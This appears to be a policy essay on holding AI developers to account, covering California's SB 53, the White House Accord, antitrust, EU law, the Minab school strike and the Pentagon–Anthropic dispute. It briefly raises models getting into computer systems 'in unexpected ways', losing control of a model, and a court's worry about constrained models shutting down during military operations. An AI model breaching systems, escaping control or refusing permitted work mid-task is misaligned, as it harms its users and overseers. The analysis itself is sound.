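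Nobody appears to have paid a fine under SB 53 yet. In September, the watchdog Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its Astra models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the assessments were meant to cover the danger of losing control of a model. Bonta sued two months later, reportedly for public nuisance and unfair competition, claims that didn't depend on SB 53's narrow definitions.

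Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack. In September, the sponsors of the three state laws, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They asked developers to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify, because government was likely to move too slowly.

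Supporters of light regulation can accept laws of this kind. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, similarly supports SB 53 because it produces evidence that later laws can use. Under such laws, companies choose their safety practices and disclose them. This approach works only if the state employs people who can check those practices. Since working on the Carnegie report, one writer has moved to Anthropic, one adviser has moved to OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that handles incident reports.

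These three laws exempt startups from most duties through a revenue threshold, so the common objection that only large firms can afford such rules has little force against them. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* estimates that only a few companies currently meet the thresholds, though more may later. But the thresholds could also let a small company, or a Chinese developer with modest revenue and efficient training methods, release a dangerous model in California with few duties to the state.

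### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It had no dates until December 3, when the companies met members of Trump's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has now agreed to do:

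- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim to" have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

The controls are supposed to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That would cover what happened to Hugging Face. But the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish, and there is no deadline for publishing their findings.

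The Accord does not yet amount to accountability by Bovens's definition. The companies must explain themselves to auditors they hire and to their own boards. A board can impose consequences, such as firing the chief executive, but it answers to shareholders, who profit from early releases. Nobody outside a company can penalize it for breaking the Accord itself.

Consumer-protection law can still penalize a company for breaking a public promise. If a company tells customers that an independent auditor checks its models, and no auditor does, an attorney general can sue it for deception. Bonta's case relies partly on this idea, since he accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its testing. The administration could also make the commitments mandatory, which it was considering in September, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

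Auditors paid by the company they inspect have a motive to please it. Economists including Esther Duflo tested a solution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Officials assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

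The companies in the Accord hire their own auditors, as the Gujarat factories did before the experiment. Assigning auditors would be harder in AI, where few people are qualified and some of them hope to work for a developer. Even a well-chosen auditor may not be free to publish all of its evidence. Anthropic, for example, made redactions to METR's October report.

In the hospital example, a good auditor might have noticed the missing tests and told the board. If the company released the model anyway, the Accord would impose no penalty, but the hospitals could use the auditor's warning as strong evidence that the company had foreseen the attack.

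### Antitrust remedies

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state governments, competitors and customers can bring cases against a dominant firm. They have to prove that it has monopoly power in a particular market and that it gained or kept that power by excluding rivals, not just by having a better product. A court can then forbid certain contracts, order the firm to share data, or break it up.

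The US government sued Google over its search engine in October 2020. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, partly by paying companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default. In September 2025, Mehta refused the Justice Department's request to make Google sell its browser, Chrome, partly because AI chatbots had started to compete with search. He banned exclusive contracts, including for Google's AI app, Gemini, and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. Both sides appealed.

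A competitor qualifies only if it poses no risk to American national security. The order can therefore help OpenAI without helping a Chinese search company, unlike the Xerox decree, which opened American patents to Japanese firms. In a separate case in April 2025, another federal judge ruled that Google had illegally monopolized two markets for advertising technology, and the government asked her to make Google sell its ad exchange.

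By contrast, the Federal Trade Commission lost its case against Meta. It had sued in December 2020 to make the company sell Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the commission hadn't shown that Meta still had a monopoly, because people also spent their time on TikTok and YouTube. The commission appealed in January 2026. Zuckerberg had warned in his 2018 notes that a break-up would strengthen Chinese companies, but Meta won in court partly because TikTok, which has a Chinese parent company, was already competing with it.

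Both cases took about five years to reach these rulings, and ChatGPT appeared halfway through. Antitrust is also the wrong tool for the hospital attack, because the problem there is a dangerous product, which a developer with a tiny market share could have released. More competition might even increase the pressure to skip tests, as in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which five teams took greater risks than two. But customers can punish a careless developer only if they can switch to another one.

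| Tool | Who can act | What they must show | Penalty | Results by December 2026 | Effect on the hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits over harm | Victims, attorneys general | Harm and its cause, or deception | Damages, fines, changes to products | Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion; no known verdict against OpenAI | Up to $2 billion if the hospitals win |
| State frontier laws | Mainly attorneys general | A broken duty, such as a missing report | $1 million per violation in California | No known fines | A few million dollars at most |
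| White House Accord | Company boards, and informally the White House | No set standard | None | Auditors due by December 31 | Evidence for the lawsuit |
| Antitrust | Federal and state governments, competitors, customers | A monopoly and the exclusion of rivals | Court orders, break-ups, triple damages | Google lost two cases; Meta won one | None |

### Do the penalties deter?

A company that cares only about money will release early if the extra revenue exceeds the expected penalty, which is the chance of paying the penalty times its size. The developer in the example gains $83 million by releasing early. The table shows how likely each penalty would have to be to cancel that gain:

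| Penalty | Size | Share of the developer's year | Chance needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 26 minutes | Too small even if certain |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 79 minutes | Too small even if certain |
| SB 1047, first violation, $1 billion training run | $100 million | 1.8 days | 83% |
| SB 1047, repeat violation | $300 million | 5.5 days | 28% |
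| Full damages to the hospitals | $2 billion | 36.5 days | 4.2% |
| A settlement as large as Meta's | $17.1 billion | 312 days | 0.5% |

The fines under the state laws are far too small to change the decision to release early by themselves. At the maximum fine, the early release would become unprofitable only if California were certain to find 84 separate violations. The laws may still work indirectly, by producing documents that make a lawsuit easier to win.

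Full damages are large enough, but the hospitals might not win them. The attack has a 10% chance of happening. If the hospitals would then win three times out of ten, the chance of paying is 3%, and the expected penalty is $60 million. The developer comes out $23 million ahead by releasing early, while the hospitals expect to lose $200 million before any compensation. It would wait only if it thought they had at least a 42% chance of winning. (The developer's profit from the extra month would be less than its revenue, so the real cutoff would be somewhat lower.)

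Courts can award punitive damages to make up for the cases that victims lose. If victims win 30% of the time, damages would have to be about 3.3 times the loss to match the harm on average. Juries that judge with hindsight have a similar effect because they make the company more likely to lose. Biased juries therefore don't necessarily make developers too cautious overall, though hindsight can still be unfair to a particular company.

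Fines per violation are much harder to predict, because they depend on what a court counts. California asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant it proves responsible, and it has sued two OpenAI entities. If each of the 80 incidents were one violation, the two together would owe $400,000. If a court instead counted each of a million misled Californians, one defendant would owe $2.5 billion. In a case about pelvic implants, California courts counted deceptive marketing messages one by one, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up money it made through the alleged violations, which could remove the reward for haste without anyone having to guess the right fine.

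Meta's settlement is the largest real test. The $17.1 billion payment is about 8.5% of the company's 2025 revenue, or 31 days' worth, but the states complained about conduct over many years. Meta took in about $735 billion from 2021 to 2025, so the payment is 2.3% of five years' revenue. If the disputed features raised revenue by more than that, Meta gained from them even after paying, not counting legal costs and the cost of the new limits on teenagers. If Meta had seen only a 50% chance of having to pay, the features needed to raise revenue by just 1.2% for the expected gain to match the expected payment.

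Damages can't deter a company from risks larger than everything it owns. A developer worth $500 billion loses the same amount whether its model does $500 billion or $5 trillion of damage, because it goes bankrupt either way. Compulsory insurance would help with moderately large risks, since insurers would charge careless developers more, but no insurer could cover the worst ones. For those, a government needs to act before the model is released. The Senate bill that Cruz and Klobuchar have been negotiating, for example, includes the power to block unsafe models.

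For smaller harms, liability has an advantage over testing rules in a race with other countries. A testing rule delays every developer, whereas damages are mostly paid by developers that cause harm. A careful American company would pay only for its precautions and the occasional mistaken verdict. It could still be at a disadvantage in its home market if hospitals could collect $2 billion from OpenAI but nothing from a Beijing developer whose model did the same damage.

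## Who can hold a technology firm to account abroad and in war?

A technology firm can harm people anywhere, but its home country holds most of the power to punish it and may treat it as a national champion. Economists Cecilia Rikap and Bengt-Åke Lundvall, writing for 360info, compare the technology giants to bishops in their home states' chess game for world power. The AI Now Institute says the companies pose as "too strategically important to fail".

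A foreign government can't easily question executives in California, but it can set conditions for doing business with its own population. The European Union, with about 450 million people, has gone furthest in setting such conditions.

### How European law reaches foreign companies

Three EU laws matter most here. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers "gatekeepers", platforms so large that other businesses can hardly avoid them. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own services above its rivals' or stop app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to reduce the risks from illegal content and to give researchers access to data. The AI Act applies to any company that offers an AI model or system in the EU, and to any foreign company whose system produces output that people use there.

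| Law | Maximum fine, as a share of worldwide yearly revenue | Examples of fines |
|---|---|---|
| DMA | 10%, or 20% for repeat violations | Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million (2025), Google €890 million (2026) |
| DSA | 6% | X €120 million (2025) |
| AI Act | 7% for banned uses, 3% for most other violations | None known |

Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for a large company is at least €35 million for banned uses of AI and at least €15 million for most other violations.

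On July 23, 2026, the EU fined Google $1 billion for favoring its own services in search results and for restricting app developers. South China Morning Post's *EU fines Google US$1 billion, risking US fury* (2026) calls it the largest total against one company under the Digital Markets Act. The act caps such fines at 10% of annual revenue, which would have been around $40 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet, based on its 2025 revenue of about $400 billion. The actual fine was about 0.25% of that revenue.

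The EU can also charge a gatekeeper up to 5% of its average daily revenue for each day it keeps breaking the rules. For Alphabet that would be about $55 million a day, so the total could exceed the July fine in less than three weeks. This may explain why companies usually change their conduct. The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine* (2026) reports that Google was likely to avoid further fines because regulators were pleased with its progress.

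The AI Act takes effect in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to postpone the parts on "high-risk" uses, and in 2026 the EU's lawmakers agreed on new dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can fine those developers |
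| December 2, 2027 (originally August 2026) | Rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications |
| August 2, 2028 (originally August 2027) | Rules for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as elevators |

The delay therefore gives employers and banks more time but leaves the duties of frontier developers in place. A company whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train must test it for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. If the company refuses, the Commission can order it to take the model off the European market. That would be a strong penalty for OpenAI, which sells access to its models, but a much weaker one for a Chinese developer that had already published its model's weights.

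### Paying for harm in Europe

New product liability rules are due to cover products that companies put on the EU market from December 9, 2026. They treat software, including AI, as a product. As in American product-liability cases, a victim has to show that a defect caused the harm but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. If a company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult for the victim.

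If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue its European importer or representative. This partly solves the kind of problem faced by an American hospital that could collect damages from OpenAI but not from Beijing. A European company that builds a Chinese open-weight model into its own product also becomes liable for that product.

But the hospital chain would get nothing under these rules, because they protect only individuals and don't cover purely financial losses. A patient injured by the cyberattack could sue. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop a separate proposal to make it easier to win lawsuits over carelessness with AI.

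### Tariffs against fines

The US government treats many of these laws as attacks on American companies. In February 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries that tax or fine those companies, and in August he threatened to limit chip exports as well. In December, the US trade office named European firms that it might restrict in return, including Spotify, SAP and the AI developer Mistral. A week later, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the United States.

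A government that fines an American company has to weigh this retaliation against the benefit of the fine. The EU sells roughly €530 billion of goods a year to the United States. Raising the tariff on all of them by one percentage point would add about €5.3 billion a year in duties, six times Google's fine. American importers would pay much of that, but European exporters with no part in the dispute over search results would lose sales.

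Canada gave in and dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The EU conceded less. In a joint statement that August, it promised not to charge large platforms for the internet traffic they cause and to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but it kept the DMA and the DSA. Two weeks later it fined Google €2.95 billion under its older antitrust law. It imposed the July 2026 fine even though Washington was preparing new tariffs as the existing ones expired, according to Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026).

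The delay to the AI Act is less clearly a concession. The Trump administration wanted weaker rules, but so did dozens of European companies, including Siemens and Mistral, and the technical standards that firms needed in order to comply weren't ready. Fear of tariffs could explain why the fines are far below the legal maximum, but regulators often start low under a new law.

### Is Europe protecting its own companies?

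Some critics see the DMA as industrial policy in disguise, meant to weaken American firms that Europe couldn't beat in the market. They have some evidence. Most gatekeepers are American, and Spotify, a Swedish company, campaigned for years against Apple's rules for app developers. In 2021 Andreas Schwab, who led the European Parliament's work on the DMA, told the Financial Times that the law shouldn't include a European gatekeeper "just to please" President Biden.

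But American courts have ruled against similar conduct, as in the Google search case. Another US judge ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to outside payment pages. Many of the companies that gain from the European rules are American, such as Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite.

Trump has also claimed that foreign digital rules give China's largest technology companies a "complete pass". ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is a gatekeeper, and in May 2025 the Irish privacy regulator fined TikTok €530 million. Booking.com, which is based in Amsterdam but has an American parent, is also a gatekeeper.

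The motives are probably mixed. A company that thinks a decision is protectionist can appeal to the EU's courts. That is a better check than a tariff threat because judges look at the conduct in question, whereas a tariff threat works equally well against fair and unfair fines.

### Three proposals for holding firms to account

Jarnecki and Mott (2025), researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, look for broader accountability than consumer or competition law provides. In *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, they argue that the largest technology companies now act somewhat like states. Microsoft has an office for dealing with the United Nations, and Denmark has an ambassador to the technology industry. SpaceX's satellite network, Starlink, has kept Ukrainian soldiers connected during the war with Russia.

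Starlink is a useful test for their three proposals. In 2022 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs Starlink, refused an emergency request to switch on the service near Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet. He thus decided whether a military operation could go ahead, and nobody outside the United States had the authority to question him.

The first proposal would give companies a formal place in international organizations, ranging from observer status at the United Nations to a vote on technical standards or leaders at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates the world's radio frequencies. The other members would judge a company's conduct. In the Crimean case, those members would have included Russia. Jarnecki and Mott don't specify a penalty, but the obvious one is suspension, which might have little effect on a company. A company with a vote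 could also help choose the officials who oversee it, so membership without a penalty could give it more power without making it more accountable.

Iran complained to the ITU that Starlink was operating there without permission. In 2024 the ITU board that interprets the radio rules told the United States and Norway, the countries responsible for registering the network, to stop the service in Iran. The service continued. Many people were glad, because Iranians were using Starlink to get around censorship, so an international forum can be right about the rules and still help a repressive government.

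**Stronger treaties and laws.** Jarnecki and Mott compare the second proposal to agreements on arms control and nuclear proliferation, and cite the DMA as a national or regional example. Regulators and courts would judge firms' conduct and could impose fines. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a treaty can reach private firms. International inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, and each country has to make violations a crime under its own law. A similar treaty for satellite networks could say when a company may cut off service in a war. But it would bind SpaceX only if the United States joined, and the US government is unlikely to let foreign inspectors into one of its most important military suppliers.

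The third proposal asks firms to report each year on their own international conduct and their plans. Employees, shareholders, governments and campaigners would then judge the firms, but none would be obliged to respond. SpaceX could have reported the Crimean decision and defended it in a paragraph. The only likely penalty would be bad publicity, unless a false report deceived investors or customers.

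Only the second proposal includes a judge with the power to punish, but a firm's home government can block it more easily than the others. The EU's laws avoid this problem because they depend on access to the European market, which no foreign government can veto. The reports would be more useful if such a law required them and let a regulator check them.

Jarnecki and Mott are modest about their ideas and think the status quo will probably persist. They note that earlier attempts to bring technology companies into international counter-terrorism forums had limited success. They also warn that countries may use accountability as a cover for helping their own leading companies.

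### The strike on the school in Minab

None of the European laws above applies on the battlefield. The AI Act exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. If a developer sells the same model to banks and to an army, the Act covers the banks' use but not the army's.

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 100 children. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how the research group recorded the names and ages of the dead. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to KEYT, while the lowest estimates of total deaths are around 150.

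The strike and the deaths are established, and the evidence that the United States was responsible is strong, though it comes largely from unnamed officials. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a report that an initial military inquiry pointed to an American strike, probably because of an intelligence error on the target list. Five months after the strike, the Defense Department had not accepted responsibility.

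Officials have told reporters that the military apparently believed the site was an Iranian naval base. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three people who told CNN that officers, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. According to The Decoder, the military also missed a note in the records saying that the site was a school.

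The role of AI is less certain. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images and other intelligence to help officers choose targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials acknowledged using it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review that listed excessive reliance on AI among the causes of the strike, along with old satellite images, flawed intelligence and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes the findings, but its headline overstates them by naming only AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

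If the records listed the school as a naval base, a careful analyst using them could have made the same mistake. According to Pentagon figures reported by Air Force Times, Maven recognizes objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, but that gap doesn't explain Minab if the problem was an old database entry.

Speed is a more plausible connection. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) says that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people work in parallel and prepare targets in advance, so nobody had to approve a target in 86 seconds. But producing targets faster makes more work for the people who check them, and the Pentagon had reportedly cut the office that protects civilians. More automation might even have helped, since some targeting experts think a simple comparison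 with Google Maps could have flagged the school for a human to review.

Nobody has shown publicly that Maven itself proposed the school as a target. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but Dario Amodei said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

### Who answers for a wrong target?

The laws of war require commanders to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A commander who deliberately attacks a school commits a war crime, but one who makes a careless mistake usually doesn't. In October 2015 a US aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The American military disciplined 16 of its members and charged none of them with a crime.

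A state that breaks international law has to compensate the victims, but Iran would need a court with jurisdiction over the United States. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing 290 people. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Such a case would be harder to bring now because the United States has left one of the treaties Iran relied on.

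Families of the passengers also sued the US government and the companies that built the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both claims. It held that neither the military nor its suppliers owe a duty of care to people whom American forces attack in combat, even by mistake. Families from Minab who sued Palantir would face this precedent and a separate rule that protects contractors who build equipment to the government's specifications and warn it of known dangers.

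A model developer is one step further from the strike. In a case about Anthropic, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records as undisputed that the company cannot directly see how the Defense Department uses Claude. Anthropic couldn't have checked the target or stopped the strike.

Responsibility should be divided among the government, its commanders, Palantir and Anthropic according to what each controlled, which is the fairest basis. The government chose the pace of the campaign and the size of the office that protects civilians, and commanders decided whether to recheck old intelligence. Palantir should answer for any flaw it knew about and didn't disclose, and Anthropic for whether it warned its customer about what Claude can't do reliably. Amodei says people approve targets. If they approved the one at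 Minab, a rule requiring human involvement in military decisions, like the one Trump and Xi reportedly discussed in Shenzhen, would have changed little there.

Any such judgement depends on the facts, and the Pentagon controls most of them. Central Command, which ran the campaign, received the investigators' findings in April. An official told CNN that Central Command then needed to look further because the failures went back years. In July, members of Congress pressed for the findings to be released, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Pete Hegseth heads the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. In October, his advisers told staff that the nearly finished report would not be released until after the midterm elections, according to a Bloomberg story retold in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries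 the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

Voters were one of the few groups that could have punished anyone for the strike, but they voted on November 3 without the findings. The Pentagon still hadn't released them by November 26. From January 2027, committees in the new Democratic Congress can subpoena the report and question Palantir's executives under oath.

### Punishing a developer for setting limits

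While the Pentagon was preparing for the war, it was in a dispute with Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, for which it argued Claude wasn't reliable enough.

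On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either force it to supply Claude under a law for goods essential to national security or label it a supply chain risk, a term for companies whose products might expose the military to sabotage or spying. The district court later pointed out that a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a threat to it.

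Anthropic refused. On February 27, the day before the Iran war began, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company. Removing Claude took much longer, and the military was still using it in the war in April, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

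Hegseth had used two different laws to label the company, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which have disagreed:

- **San Francisco, August 27.** Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She struck down one of the two designations and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.
- **Washington, September 25.** An appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation.

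In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

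In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) makes a serious argument for the government's side that a critical supplier should not keep control over lawful military uses of its technology. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and a general who depends on a tool needs to know that it will work. The same reasoning makes Musk's decision about Crimea look troubling, even to people who like Anthropic's limits.

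But Anthropic's limits were contract terms that the department was free to reject. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software, and it offered to help the department switch suppliers. Judge Lin accepted that the government can choose any vendor it likes. The penalties went far beyond that choice, since they covered contractors' private business and agencies that had nothing to do with weapons. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

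The dispute is also evidence against a simple version of the competitiveness argument. The same administration that warned against burdening AI companies tried to cut off one of the three leading companies from the government and its contractors. It was evidently willing to weaken a national champion that wouldn't do what it wanted. Other developers now know that they can lose government business by setting a safety limit, which makes them less likely to set one.

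A contract is a weak way to settle whether a machine may choose whom to kill, because the department can change suppliers and the next one may set no limits. Congress could write Anthropic's two limits into law. They would then bind the military whichever model it used, and no company would have a veto.
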